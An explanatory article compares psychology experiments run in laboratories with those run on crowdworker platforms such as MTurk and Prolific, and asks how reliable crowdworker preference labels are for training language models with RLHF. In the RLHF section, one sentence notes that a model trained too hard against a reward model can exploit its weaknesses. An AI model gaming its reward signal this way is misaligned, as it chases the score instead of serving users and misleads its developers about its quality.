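# Crowdworkers in the laboratory's place: which effects reproduce online, and how reliable crowdworker judgements are as feedback for training AI

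## Laboratory effects, crowdworkers and preference labels

A crowdworker is a person whom a researcher or company recruits and pays through an online platform to do short tasks or take part in studies. Psychologists use crowdworkers in experiments that were once run on undergraduates in a laboratory, and they have spent more than a decade checking whether the results are the same. AI developers show similar workers two answers written by a language model, ask which is better, and train the model on the choices. How far the psychologists' findings apply to this second use depends on what their experiments established and on how the choices enter the training.

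### What the laboratory controls

A laboratory effect is a difference in average behaviour between experimental conditions that researchers first found with supervised participants. In the Stroop effect, for example, people asked to name the colour of a word's letters take longer when the word names a different colour ("blue" in red letters) than when the two match. Crump, McDonnell and Gureckis (2013), in *Evaluating Amazon's Mechanical Turk as a Tool for Experimental Behavioral Research*, ran the task online with 40 crowdworkers, who typed the colour names on their own keyboards and earned ten cents each for about five minutes' work. Because single response times vary a good deal, each worker did 48 trials of each kind. On average, workers took 859 milliseconds to start typing when word and colour matched and 1,152 when they clashed. An earlier study that also used typed answers had found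 809 and 1,023.

In a laboratory, the experimenter picks the computer and can use hardware and software that guarantee timing to the millisecond. The room is quiet, and someone is there to notice if a participant has misread the instructions. Online, the experimenter has none of these controls. Workers use different computers and browsers, which delay pictures and keypresses by amounts the experimenter doesn't know. Crump and colleagues point out that a worker might watch television or cook breakfast during the task, or take a long break partway through. Workers on Mechanical Turk, which they used, were also anonymous, so a researcher could not check a stated age or rule out that a program was filling in the answers.

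Online experiments also have the advantage of collecting data faster, and an experimenter who never meets the participants has less chance of nudging them towards the expected result. The participants are more varied than a class of psychology students, but they do not represent the general public. American workers on Mechanical Turk tended to be younger and better educated than the US population, with lower incomes.

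### How Mechanical Turk and Prolific work

Amazon Mechanical Turk, or MTurk, was for years the main source of crowdworkers for academic research, but it no longer exists. The Next Web's *Amazon is closing Mechanical Turk, the human workforce it sold as AI* (2026) reported Amazon's announcement that it would shut the 21-year-old marketplace, and Amazon's *FAQs* (2026) give 30 September 2026 as the date of permanent closure. MTurk's rules still matter because most of the older evidence on crowdworkers comes from it.

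A "requester", who might be a psychologist or a company, posted a task with a short description and a price. Amazon called each task a HIT, for human intelligence task. A HIT could be as small as supplying keywords for a photograph or as large as a whole experiment on the researcher's own website. Workers browsed the list, accepted a task, and either submitted it or returned it unfinished for someone else to take. The requester had 30 days to approve the work and pay, or to reject it and pay nothing. Work that nobody reviewed in that time counted as approved. According to Amazon's *FAQs* for workers, requesters could reject work if they believed the answer was wrong, the task was incomplete or the worker had not followed the instructions. Amazon did not judge these decisions.

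Rejections mattered to workers beyond the lost payment, because requesters screened workers by approval rate, the share of their submitted tasks that had been approved. Amazon's *Selecting eligible workers*, a guide for requesters, uses a threshold of 95 per cent as its example. The guide explains that a worker's rate stayed at 100 per cent until they had submitted 100 assignments, so that one early rejection would not disqualify a newcomer. A requester who set only this filter therefore let every newcomer through. Requesters could add other filters, such as a minimum number of approved tasks, a country, or the "Masters" badge that Amazon gave to workers with a long record of success.

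Requesters set the pay. Amazon added a fee of 20 per cent, and another 20 per cent for any task assigned to ten or more workers, according to Amazon's *Pricing*. An experiment that paid 60 participants a dollar each therefore cost $84.

Prolific, a rival platform that began with a focus on academic research, is still running and has tighter rules. Prolific's *What is your pricing?* gives a minimum of £6 or $8 an hour and recommends at least £9 or $12. (The Stroop experiment's rate of ten cents for five minutes comes to $1.20 an hour.) Prolific charges universities and non-profits a fee of a third of what participants earn, and companies about 43 per cent. Researchers can choose participants using several hundred filters, from first language to political affiliation. Most filters rely on what participants report about themselves, but Prolific verifies age and country of residence, and takes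 approval rates from participants' record on the platform.

Researchers on Prolific review each submission, as they do on MTurk, and then approve and pay for it, reject it, or ask the participant to return it. The permitted grounds for rejection are narrower than on MTurk. Prolific's *Who should I reject?* lists skipping crucial questions, failing attention checks (one is enough in a study under five minutes, while longer studies require more than one failure), lack of effort, failing a check for authentic answers, and finishing exceptionally fast. "Exceptionally fast" means three standard deviations below the average time, so if a study takes ten minutes on average with a standard deviation of four, no one can finish fast enough to be rejected for speed. Researchers may not reject people for being slow, or for scoring below an accuracy threshold on the task itself. Prolific removes participants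 who collect too many rejections.

An approval rate thus measures how often requesters accepted a worker's submissions. When a task has a right answer, such as transcribing a receipt, acceptance is some evidence of accuracy. But when a task asks for an opinion, the requester has nothing to check the answer against, and a worker who chose carelessly but at a plausible speed will usually get paid.

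### How much research runs online

In *Crowdsourcing Samples in Cognitive Science*, Stewart, Chandler and Paolacci searched the full text of four journals for mentions of MTurk or a similar marketplace. In 2017, 24 per cent of articles in *Cognition* mentioned one, as did 29 per cent in *Cognitive Psychology*, 31 per cent in *Cognitive Science* and 11 per cent in the *Journal of Experimental Psychology: Learning, Memory, and Cognition*. Five years earlier, the share was 5 per cent or less in all four. These figures probably overstate use slightly, since an article can mention a platform without recruiting from it. Stewart and colleagues expected nearly half of all cognitive science articles to involve crowdworkers within a few years.

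No later count is directly comparable. The closest is in *Practices in Data-Quality Evaluation*, a review that found 3,298 articles from 2022, across 200 psychology journals, with original data from online questionnaires. That is a number rather than a share, and it includes questionnaires sent to students, patients or anyone else with a link. Still, it shows that collecting data from unsupervised people at home had become ordinary practice in psychology by then. On Prolific alone, participants completed more than 380,000 studies and tasks in 2025, though that total includes work for AI companies (Sinha, 2025, *Prolific in 2025*).

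### From a choice to a trained model

AI developers turned to human judgements because they could not write down what they wanted. A programmer can define a win in chess, but nobody has a formula for a helpful answer. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes preference data as a proxy for the objective that developers cannot define. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model on that proxy.

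The process usually starts with a language model that developers have already trained on a large body of text and then on good answers written by people.

1. A person reads a prompt and two answers to it, and chooses one. The choice is a preference label, and the person who gives it is a labeller.
2. Developers train a second model, the reward model, on many such labels. It takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number, the reward, which should be higher for answers that people would choose.
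3. The language model writes answers to further prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the language model so that high-scoring answers become more likely.

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) takes an example from PRISM, a public collection of users' choices between model answers. A user asked whether the model knew who the South African president was. One model answered "Jacob Zuma". Another named Cyril Ramaphosa and suggested checking a recent source, and the user preferred that answer.

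To turn choices into scores, developers need an assumption about how the two are connected. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. If answer A has reward rA and answer B has reward rB, then

P(A chosen over B) = 1/(1 + exp(−(rA − rB))).

Suppose the reward model gives the Ramaphosa answer 2.0 and the Zuma answer 0.5. The difference is 1.5, so the formula gives a probability of about 0.82 that a labeller will choose Ramaphosa. If the rewards were equal, the probability would be 0.5. Only the difference enters the formula, so adding ten points to both rewards would change nothing. A reward therefore has no meaning on its own, and we can learn from labels only how much better one answer is than another.

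Training adjusts the reward model to make the labels it has seen as probable as possible. For each label, the training procedure computes a penalty, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the labeller's choice. In the example, the penalty is 0.20 if the labeller chose Ramaphosa and 1.70 if the labeller chose Zuma. A label that disagrees with the current scores therefore changes them much more than one that agrees. The formula allows for some disagreement, since it predicts that about 18 labellers in 100 will pick the lower-scoring answer. But it has no term for a labeller who clicked without reading, and a mistake that most labellers make will affect the scores as if it were a preference.

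The third step multiplies the influence of each label. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI built InstructGPT, an early and influential model of this kind. Labellers ranked four to nine answers at a time, which yields 6 to 36 pairs per prompt, and OpenAI trained the reward model on their rankings for about 33,000 prompts. The reinforcement learning then used about 31,000 prompts for which the reward model, rather than the labellers, judged the answers.

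That stand-in is imperfect, so a language model trained too hard to raise its score can exploit the stand-in's weaknesses instead of giving better answers. Developers therefore subtract from the score a penalty that grows as the model moves away from its starting point. Some newer methods skip the separate reward model and train the language model directly on the pairs, but they depend on the same labels.

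### Four premises

The tests of online experiments look reassuring for anyone who wants to use crowdworkers' choices in this way. Spelled out, the reasoning has four premises:

1. Crowdworkers reproduce laboratory effects.
2. So they attend to the task and understand it.
3. So their single judgements are repeatable.
4. So those judgements are a sound training signal.

Psychologists themselves have inferred the second premise from the first. Crump and colleagues saw error rates of about 5 per cent in their Stroop task and concluded that the workers could understand and follow the instructions. That conclusion is fair for the Stroop task, since a person who ignored the instructions would have got most of the clashing words wrong. It is less clearly justified for a task with longer instructions and no correct answer.

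The third premise requires more than attention, because a difference between averages can be stable even when individual answers are not. The fourth requires even more, since a person can give the same wrong answer every time. In *Position*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue that RLHF assumes that people have a preference between the answers, that the labelling task captures it, and that combining many labels recovers the truth when people disagree. For example, one labeller may read "helpful" as "informative" and another as "emotionally supportive", so both could be consistent while judging different things. Ghafouri and colleagues also accept that the assumptions plausibly hold where one answer is clearly better. The premises may well hold for a question about the South African president but fail for one about whether a reply is too political.

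Another gap is that AI companies have often used screened contractors rather than anonymous platform workers. For InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 people through the freelance marketplace Upwork and the data company Scale AI, chose them with a screening test, trained them, and answered their questions in a shared chat room. The AI company Anthropic asked people it called crowdworkers to pick the more helpful and honest of two responses, but it too hired some of them through Upwork, where it could easily pay by the hour. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) explains that the company vetted workers lightly, judging mainly how sophisticated and varied their conversations with the model were, not whether their choices agreed with anyone else's.

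So the comparison between experimental participants and labellers is partly an analogy, and it is closer for some labellers than for others. Prolific, which served academics in its early years, now sells preference data to AI developers, a service it advertises in *The human intelligence layer for frontier AI*. Sinha counts more than 11,000 of its participants as specialists in AI annotation. Studies of online participants are fairly direct evidence about labels from a pool like that. They are less direct evidence about labels from a small team whose members have passed a screening test and have someone to ask when they are unsure. Such a team may well be more careful than the average platform worker, but its members also have to choose between two answers when neither is plainly better.

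## An average effect, a repeatable answer and a correct answer

A laboratory effect that reappears online is an average across many responses. To be useful, a single preference label should be reliable, meaning that the labeller would give the same answer if shown the same pair again. It should also be valid, meaning that it measures what the developer takes it to measure. Where a question has a right answer, a valid label is a correct one. A successful online replication is only weak evidence that single judgements are reliable or valid.

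### Averaging over trials

Suppose people respond 15 milliseconds more slowly on average in one condition than in another, and single response times in each condition have a standard deviation of 100 milliseconds. The difference between one trial from each condition then averages 15 ms, but its standard deviation is √(100² + 100²), or about 141 ms, because it contains the noise of both trials. If the noise follows a normal distribution, the slower condition will produce the slower response in about 54 per cent of such pairs, compared with 50 per cent by chance.

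Averaging reduces noise in proportion to the square root of the number of trials. With 600 trials in each condition, the standard error of the difference is 141/√600, or about 5.8 ms. The effect is now 2.6 standard errors from zero, past the usual threshold of about two for statistical significance.

The 600 trials can be spread across many people. If 60 participants each do ten trials per condition, and all have the same underlying effect, the group average is just as precise. But each participant's own average difference has a standard error of about 45 ms, three times the size of the effect, so about 37 per cent of them would seem to show the opposite effect. Larger effects need less averaging. The Stroop effect that Crump and colleagues measured online, for example, was 293 ms.

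A preference label is often one person's answer. To save money, OpenAI had most of the comparisons for InstructGPT labelled by only one contractor each. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) used a dataset with four annotations per comparison but kept only one of them, to imitate how developers usually collect labels. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) needed at least two labels per comparison to measure disagreement, and had to discard most of one dataset because most of its pairs had only one labeller. According to *Whose Gold?* (2026), few public datasets keep several people's separate labels for the same pair.

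A single label can still be informative if one answer is much better than the other. In the Bradley–Terry model, a reward difference of about 0.17 gives a 54 per cent chance of choosing the better answer, which is close to a coin toss. The difference in the example about the South African president was 1.5, which gave 82 per cent. A reward model also averages, since it learns from thousands of comparisons, but it averages over different pairs rather than over repeated judgements of the same pair.

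### How careless participants affect an average

An average effect can also survive a fair amount of inattention. Suppose a share c of participants click without reading, so that they behave the same way in both conditions, with an average of m. If the attentive participants average μA in one condition and μB in the other, the two group averages are

(1 − c)μA + cm and (1 − c)μB + cm.

Subtracting one mean from the other leaves (1 − c)(μA − μB). The careless participants' average cancels out, and the effect shrinks to (1 − c) times its original size. If one participant in five is careless, an effect of d = 0.5 becomes 0.4.

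The sample needed to detect an effect is inversely proportional to the square of the effect's size, so here it must be 1/(1 − c)², or 1.56, times as large. A common rule of thumb is that an experiment with two groups needs about 16/d² people in each for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the effect. That means 64 per group if everyone pays attention and 100 if a fifth do not. With half the participants careless, the experiment would need four times as many people, but it could still detect the effect.

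This calculation assumes that careless people are equally common in both conditions and do not change the spread of scores. Random clicking often widens the spread, which would reduce d further. If one condition is more tedious, more people may stop paying attention there, which would bias the difference between the averages as well as shrink it.

So an effect can replicate even when a sizeable minority of participants are careless. The carelessness shows up more clearly in individual answers. *Online panels in social science research* gave a personality questionnaire to members of Prime Panels, an online participant pool. Those who had failed a screening question answered different questions about the same trait inconsistently, with reliability of 0.6 or lower for three of the five traits. Among those who passed, reliability was similar to published figures.

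An experimenter can make up for careless participants by recruiting more people, but this works less well for labels. If attentive labellers choose the better answer 90 per cent of the time and a fifth of labellers choose at random, the share of correct labels is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.5, or 82 per cent. Hiring more labellers to judge other pairs doesn't correct the careless labels.

### The reliability paradox

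Even when participants pay attention, a task may produce a solid average effect but individual scores that change when people repeat it. Hedge, Powell and Sumner (2017), in *The reliability paradox*, point out that psychologists use "reliable" in two senses. Experimenters call an effect reliable if it nearly always replicates, while researchers who study differences between people call a measure reliable if it ranks people in the same order each time.

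Hedge and colleagues took seven well-known tasks and gave them to three groups of undergraduates, 154 people in all. Each student did three or four of the tasks in a laboratory, with an experimenter present, and did them again about three weeks later. The main measure was the intraclass correlation (ICC):

ICC = variance between people / (variance between people + error variance + variance between sessions).

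An ICC of 1 would mean that all the variation in scores came from stable differences between people, and 0 that none of it did. Researchers usually call 0.6 good and 0.8 excellent. Five of the tasks gave these results (there are two figures where two groups did the task):

| Task | Average effect | ICC |
|---|---|---|
| Posner cueing | People detect a target faster where an arrow has pointed | 0.70 |
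| Stroop | People name a colour more slowly when the word clashes with it | 0.60, 0.66 |
| Flanker | People report an arrow's direction more slowly when neighbouring arrows point the other way | 0.40, 0.57 |
| SNARC | People respond faster to small numbers with the left hand and to large ones with the right | 0.22 |
| Navon | People identify a large letter faster than the small letters it consists of | 0 |

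The Navon effect was robust and about the same size in both sessions, but a student's score in the first session did not predict their score in the second. The students' answers to a questionnaire on sensation seeking were consistent, with ICCs between 0.87 and 0.91, so the students were not simply erratic. The figures come from small groups, and some are fragile. Leaving out one unusual participant lowers the Posner figure from 0.70 to 0.56.

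The flanker task shows why the figures are low. In the first group, response times had ICCs of 0.74 when the arrows matched and 0.66 when they clashed, but the difference between the two had an ICC of only 0.40. Some people are generally faster than others, and subtracting one response time from the other removes that stable variation. The remaining flanker effect varies little from person to person. The measurement error was about 15 ms. If the group's average effect did not shift between sessions, an ICC of 0.40 means that people's true effects had a standard deviation of only about 12 ms.

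Krajcsi (2026) gives the general explanation in *Reliability and statistical power*. Noise and real differences between people both make an average effect harder to detect, but noise makes individual scores less reliable, while real differences make them more reliable. The test for an average effect depends on the sum of the two variances, and reliability is the share of that sum that comes from real differences. For example, two tasks might each produce an average effect of 50 ms. In one, the variance between people is 100 and the error variance is 300. In the other, the figures are reversed. Both add up to 400, so the effects are equally easy to detect, but the reliabilities are 0.25 and 0.75. Researchers therefore can't judge how reliable individual scores are from whether an effect replicates.

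Crowdworkers show a similar pattern. For *Uncovering the structure of self-regulation through data-driven ontology discovery*, 522 MTurk workers completed 22 questionnaires and 37 behavioural tasks, and 150 of them repeated it all. An analysis of the repeated tests found high reliability for the questionnaires but not for the tasks. *Test-Retest Reliability of Two Computationally-Characterised Affective Bias Tasks* found low to moderate reliability among Prolific participants, and suggested that a fixed payment may have encouraged some of them to rush.

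Researchers can measure individuals more reliably by redesigning tasks or adding trials. *Calibration of cognitive tests to address the reliability paradox for decision-conflict tasks* describes two tasks that measured individuals reliably in under 100 trials each: a redesigned flanker task and a combination of the Stroop task with a similar one. *A measure of reliability convergence to select and optimize cognitive tasks* tested more than 250 people over several days and found that reliability rose with the number of trials, though some tasks may need more than one session. Both remedies require many responses from each person, but a labeller usually judges a pair only once.

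The paradox does not show that preference labels are unreliable. An ICC can be low because everyone behaves alike, which would help a developer by making labellers interchangeable. Developers also want to distinguish between answers, whereas Hedge and colleagues wanted to distinguish between people. But the same kind of ratio matters in both cases. Whether a labeller repeats a choice depends on how far apart the two answers seem relative to the labeller's own inconsistency, and we cannot determine that from an average effect in a psychology experiment.

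### Individual scores in the laboratory and online

Testing people at home could still make their individual scores worse. McConnell, Hintz and Meyer (2024), in *Individual differences in online research*, compared 149 people who took 15 tests in a laboratory with 515 who took them online, using the same software. All were young Dutch speakers, most of them students. The tests covered vocabulary, grammar, memory, speaking speed and reasoning.

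The two groups' scores were almost the same, and none of the differences was statistically distinguishable from zero. The average vocabulary score was 176.1 in the laboratory and 176.8 online, with a similar spread. The clearest gap was in spelling, where the online group scored 0.63 and the laboratory group 0.59, a difference of about 0.28 standard deviations. McConnell and colleagues suspect that some people at home looked words up, which the instructions did not forbid. The laboratory group did slightly better on a hard 20-minute reasoning test, perhaps because some online participants lost interest.

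McConnell and colleagues also checked whether each test measured the same underlying ability, with about the same amount of error, in both settings. Thirteen of the 15 tests did, and the exceptions were spelling and naming the opposite of a word. Other evidence also suggests that testing people at home adds little noise. *Validation of an online imitation-inhibition task* examined a task in which people have to resist copying a movement. The main effect had a reliability of 0.81 both in the laboratory and online, calculated by comparing each person's odd and even trials.

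This is encouraging, but the participants in the Dutch study were not crowdworkers, and the study compared two different groups of people. The groups' scores had a similar average, spread and structure, but that doesn't show that any one person would get the same score twice. McConnell and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which 127 people did several tasks both in the laboratory and online, a week apart. The averages matched, but the correlations between people's scores in the two sessions ranged from 0.33 to 0.73.

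*Comparing Web-Based and Lab-Based Cognitive Assessment* (Backx, Skirrow and colleagues, 2020) found similar results with 51 adults who took memory, planning and attention tests both at home and in the laboratory. Intraclass correlations (ICCs) between the two settings ranged from 0.23 to 0.67. Accuracy was about the same in both, but responses were slower at home. Response times on two of the tests still had ICCs of 0.60 or more, so a measure can rank people by speed fairly consistently even when the times it records are inaccurate.

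Hedge and colleagues found similarly low figures when both sessions took place in a laboratory, so the internet does not explain all of this inconsistency. Moving a test online seems to do little damage to individual scores, at least for motivated students. But many laboratory tasks do not measure individuals well, so matching the laboratory is a modest standard for single judgements.

### Repeating a wrong answer

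People may reliably give the same wrong answer. In one of the three short puzzles in the Cognitive Reflection Test, a bat and a ball cost $110 together, the bat costs $100 more than the ball, and people have to work out the price of the ball. The correct answer is $5, but many people answer $10, which would make the bat $110 and the total $120.

Meyer, Zhou and Frederick (2018), in *The non-effects of repeated exposure to the Cognitive Reflection Test*, tracked 14,053 MTurk workers who took the test between one and 25 times. In the largest set of surveys, about 42 per cent of workers solved the bat-and-ball problem the first time they appeared. Workers who had given the wrong answer of $10 gave it again 89 per cent of the time when they saw the problem again, and those who had answered correctly repeated their answer 92 per cent of the time. Repeatability alone therefore barely distinguished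 wrong answers from correct ones.

The whole test shows the same stability. Stagnaro, Pennycook and Rand (2018), in *Performance on the Cognitive Reflection Test is stable across time*, compared the first and last scores of 3,302 MTurk workers who had taken it in at least two of 11 studies, on average more than a year apart. The correlation was 0.81, which is high for a three-question test. But 1,139 of the workers got no questions right the first time, and 73 per cent of those got none right again.

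Psychologists can still use these wrong answers. The test is meant to measure whether people question their first thought, and an answer of $10 is good evidence that someone did not. Meyer and colleagues found that scores also correlated with workers' self-reported results on the SAT, the American college entrance test. Developers who collect preference labels need the label itself to be correct, because they use it to learn about the two answers being compared, not about the labeller.

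### From agreement to accuracy

Developers rarely have a list of correct preferences to check labels against, so they often look at how frequently two labellers agree. Under strict assumptions, it is possible to work out accuracy from agreement. Suppose that each question has two options, one of them right, and that each rater is right with probability p. Suppose also that the raters err independently, so that one rater's mistake on an item makes the other's no more likely. Two raters agree if both are right or both are wrong, which happens with probability

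a = p² + (1 − p)².

Solving for p, each rater's chance of being right, gives p = (1 + √(2a − 1))/2, where a is the rate of agreement. InstructGPT's labellers agreed about 73 per cent of the time, which gives a p of about 0.84. Two raters can therefore disagree on more than a quarter of items even when each is right on about five in six. When two such raters agree, they are both right about 96 per cent of the time.

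A majority vote does better than a single rater. Three raters reach the right majority if all three are right, or if exactly two are:

p³ + 3p²(1 − p).

With p at 0.84, the majority of three raters would be correct 93 per cent of the time, and the majority of five 97 per cent. This is a strong argument for collecting several labels per item if the raters' errors really are independent.

Independence is a standard assumption in work on crowdsourcing. *Evaluating Crowdsourcing Participants in the Absence of Ground-Truth* (2016), for example, assumes that raters' labels are independent given the true answer, and evaluates each rater by how well the other raters' labels predict theirs. This assumption is reasonable if mistakes come from slips of attention, but it fails when the item itself misleads people, as the bat-and-ball problem does, because most of them then make the same mistake. A rater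 who answered such an item correctly would look unreliable.

If each rater is right only 40 per cent of the time on some items, the majority-of-three formula gives 35 per cent, which is worse than a single rater. With five raters the figure falls to 32 per cent, and adding more would bring it closer to zero. The agreement rate would not always be low enough to reveal the problem. If an item misled nine raters in ten, two raters would agree on it 82 per cent of the time.

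A mixture of ordinary and misleading items can therefore produce the same 73 per cent agreement with lower accuracy. If a fifth of items are misleading, and raters are right 40 per cent of the time on those and 88 per cent of the time on the rest, overall agreement is still about 73 per cent. But the average rater is right on 78 per cent of items rather than 84, and a majority of three is right on 84 per cent rather than 93. Even if raters judge each item independently of one another, their errors cluster on the same items, and the simple formula does not account for this.

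The formula also gives the same agreement rate for raters who are right 84 per cent of the time and raters who are right 16 per cent of the time, so using it means assuming that raters do better than chance. It works only when there are exactly two options. In one dataset that *Whose Gold?* examined, pairs of experts who used a five-point scale disagreed 50.1 per cent of the time, which is more than the formula can produce for any value of p. Differences in accuracy between raters matter less. A rater who is right 95 per cent of the time and one who is right 76 per cent of the time would also agree on about 73 per cent of items, and their average accuracy would be close to the 84 per cent that the formula gives.

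For preferences, the most doubtful assumption is that there is a right answer. If 84 per cent of people prefer short answers and 16 per cent prefer long ones, and everyone would make the same choice every time, two labellers picked at random would again agree about 73 per cent of the time, although nobody has made a mistake. A majority of three would choose the short answer 93 per cent of the time, and so would usually outvote a real minority preference. Asking the same labellers again would help to separate stable tastes from random error. Finding errors that most labellers share requires another check, such as items whose correct answer the developer already knows.

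## Reaction-time and perception experiments

The most direct evidence that laboratory effects reappear online comes from tasks that record quick responses to simple displays. After the Stroop task, Crump and colleagues ran six more on Mechanical Turk. They offered 60 places in each experiment, but some people who accepted did not finish. All but the last of the new tasks had the same pay and length as the Stroop task, with 80 to 100 trials. They were testing whether a well-known difference between conditions would appear at all, not whether response times would match a laboratory's to the millisecond.

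### Six effects that reappeared

In the task-switching experiment, workers saw a digit and a cue. They judged whether the digit was odd or even if the cue was "ODD/EVEN", and whether it was below or above five if the cue was "SMALL/BIG". The cue varied at random, and people tend to be slower just after it changes. The flanker task used letters instead of arrows, and workers identified the middle letter of five.

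In the Simon task, workers pressed a key on the left for a red square and a key on the right for a green one. The square's position doesn't affect which key is correct, but people respond more slowly when the square appears on the opposite side from that key. In the cueing task, a white square flashed on one side of the screen, and workers pressed the space bar as soon as a green X appeared on either side. If the X follows quickly, people detect it faster on the side that flashed.

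| Task | Workers | Slower condition | Effect online | Effect in a laboratory study |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stroop | 40 | Word and colour clash | 293 ms | 214 ms |
| Task switching | 55 | The task has just changed | 225 ms | – |
| Flanker | 52 | Surrounding letters differ | 70 ms | 43 ms |
| Simon | 58 | Square and key are on opposite sides | 47 ms | 22 ms |
| Cueing | 50 | X appears away from the flash | 15 ms | – |

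The laboratory figures come from studies that Crump and colleagues cite for comparison. All three are smaller than the online figures, but the procedures differed. For example, the laboratory session for the Simon task had six times as many trials, and its participants were about 100 ms faster overall. The table therefore shows that the online effects have the right direction and roughly the right size, but not that the two settings give the same numbers.

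The cueing experiment was a harder test than the others because its effect was so small. As in laboratories, the effect reversed when the X appeared 400 ms or more after the flash. Workers were then 24 ms slower to detect the X where the flash had been than elsewhere. Few workers could have produced this less obvious pattern by guessing what the experimenters wanted.

The sixth effect, the attentional blink, is a drop in accuracy. People often miss a second target if it appears within about half a second of the first. Fifty-two workers watched streams of letters that changed every 100 ms, and had to identify a white letter and then say whether a black X had followed it. They detected the X 43 per cent of the time when it was the first letter after the white one, 23 per cent when it was the second, and 78 per cent when it was the eighth. The dip and gradual recovery match the laboratory pattern.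 *QRTEngine* (Barnhoorn, Haasnoot and colleagues, 2014) later reported both the Stroop effect and the attentional blink in new groups of MTurk workers, using different software.

### Masked priming

The seventh experiment was only a partial success. Thirty-two workers did 572 trials each, for 50 cents. On each trial, a pair of arrows pointing left or right (the prime) flashed for 16 to 96 ms. A row of hash signs (the mask) then replaced it for 100 ms, and after a short blank a second pair of arrows appeared. Workers pressed a key to show which way the second pair pointed.

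In the laboratory study that Crump and colleagues tried to replicate, primes that pointed the same way as the target made people faster if they were shown for 64 ms or more, but slower if they were shown for 48 ms or less. The usual explanation for this reversal is that the motor system automatically suppresses a response set off by an unseen prime. Online, matching primes made workers 20 ms faster when shown for 80 ms and 34 ms faster when shown for 96 ms. Primes shown for 16 to 64 ms had no significant effect.

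A shortage of trials probably doesn't explain the missing reversal. With 16 ms primes, workers were on average 5 ms faster when the arrows matched, and the reported test implies a standard error of about 4 ms. In the laboratory study, people were about 12 ms slower when the arrows matched, which is more than four standard errors from the workers' average.

The display is the more likely cause. A typical screen refreshes 60 times a second, so an image can stay up only for a whole number of 16.7 ms frames. If a web browser removes a prime one frame late, a 16 ms prime lasts twice as long as it should, but an 80 ms prime lasts only a fifth longer.

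This explanation is an inference, because Crump and colleagues did not measure what appeared on workers' screens, but it fits the technology of the time. *Realistic precision and accuracy of online experiment platforms, web browsers, and devices* (Anwyl-Irvine, Dalmaijer and colleagues, 2020) reports that high-resolution timers began to appear in browsers only in 2013, the year Crump and colleagues published their results.

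Barnhoorn and colleagues repeated the arrow experiment on MTurk with software that ties each change of picture to the redrawing of the screen. The reversal appeared in the data from 53 workers. Matching primes slowed responses by 10 ms when shown for 16 ms and by 14 ms when shown for 32 ms. They also slowed responses by 10 ms when shown for 48 ms, but this effect was just short of statistical significance. When shown for 80 and 96 ms, they sped responses up by 11 and 16 ms, respectively.

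However, Barnhoorn and colleagues had also changed the mask from hash signs to randomly placed lines. That could matter, since Schlaghecken, Rowley and colleagues report in *The negative compatibility effect* (2008) that researchers still disagreed about when the reversal occurs, and that some thought it might depend on the stimuli. Better timing may therefore only partly explain why the second attempt worked.

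*Does online masked priming pass the test?* (Angele, Baciero and colleagues, 2022) tested newer software with a different kind of masked priming. Prolific participants saw a row of hash signs for half a second, then a very brief lower-case word (the prime), then a string of capital letters, and decided whether the capitals spelled an English word. In laboratories, people decide faster when the prime is the same word as the capitals, and the size of this effect depends closely on how long the prime lasts. They are about 35 to 47 ms faster when it lasts 50 ms, but less than 10 ms faster when it lasts 20 ms or less.

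The online results were close to this. Among 77 participants in the first experiment, the average saving was 41 ms with 50 ms primes and 22 ms with 33.3 ms primes. Among 79 in the second, it was 18 ms with 33.3 ms primes and 2 ms with 16.7 ms primes. A laboratory would also have found almost no saving with the shortest primes, so that result is not another failure. Participants used their own computers, tablets or phones, so the software must have controlled display times fairly well on these devices, at least on average.

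### How accurately browsers measure time

Other researchers have tested browsers' timing directly, using a light sensor to detect the picture and a mechanical finger to press the key after a known delay. The two kinds of error that matter are lag, a constant delay that makes every response seem slower than it was, and jitter, which varies from trial to trial.

*The timing mega-study* (Bridges, Pitiot and colleagues, 2020) found average lags of 8 to 67 ms across the combinations of software, browser and operating system it tested, with jitter below 10 ms in all of them. These are best-case figures, because the study used a high-performance button box instead of a keyboard. *Mental chronometry in the pocket?* (Pronk, Wiers and colleagues, 2019) tested two ordinary laptops and two phones with several browsers, and found lags of 58 to 133 ms and jitter of about 2 to 16 ms.

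A lag of 133 ms need not spoil an experiment on a 15 ms effect. If the same person does both conditions on the same device, the lag adds the same amount to each and disappears when the experimenter subtracts one from the other. Jitter does not cancel, but it is small compared with human variation. Bridges and colleagues cite an experiment in which response times in a simple choice had a standard deviation of more than 80 ms. If a device adds independent jitter of 16 ms, the total standard deviation becomes √(80² + 16²), or about 82 ms, and the experimenter needs only about 4 per cent more trials to compensate.

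Comparing one person's speed with another's is riskier than comparing conditions, since people's devices may have different lags. In simulations by Pronk and colleagues, device error lowered the reliability of people's average response times by between 0.12 and 0.21, but lowered the reliability of differences between conditions by at most 0.012. Reimers and Stewart (2014) had similarly concluded that browsers were accurate enough to detect differences between conditions in most experiments, but less suitable for some studies that correlate response times with other traits.

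Timing is still unreliable when online experiments show pictures very briefly. The best method that Pronk and colleagues tried showed a picture for exactly the right number of frames in 81 per cent of trials. On a 2016 MacBook running Chrome or Safari, most pictures meant to last three frames lasted only one. The devices are now old, but the result shows why an experiment with a 50 ms prime can work on one participant's computer and not on another's.

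### Nine effects, each tested twice

Crowdworkers may have done an experiment before, which could weaken its effect. Zwaan, Pecher and colleagues tested this with nine well-known effects on MTurk and published their plan in advance (*Participant Nonnaiveté and the reproducibility of cognitive psychology*, 2017).

Three of the effects concerned perception and action: the Simon effect, the flanker effect and arrow priming. Three concerned memory. People remember repeated words better if the repetitions are spaced out, they remember the beginning and end of a list better than the middle, and they falsely recognise words related to the ones they saw. The other three concerned language. People respond faster to a word if it follows a related word or has already appeared in the experiment, and they recognise a pictured object faster if it has the shape a sentence implied.

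Workers did an experiment twice, three or four days apart. In each experiment, 80 people got the same materials the second time and 80 got new ones. All nine effects appeared in the first session, and for each one the data were more than 10,000 times as probable if the predicted effect existed as if it did not.

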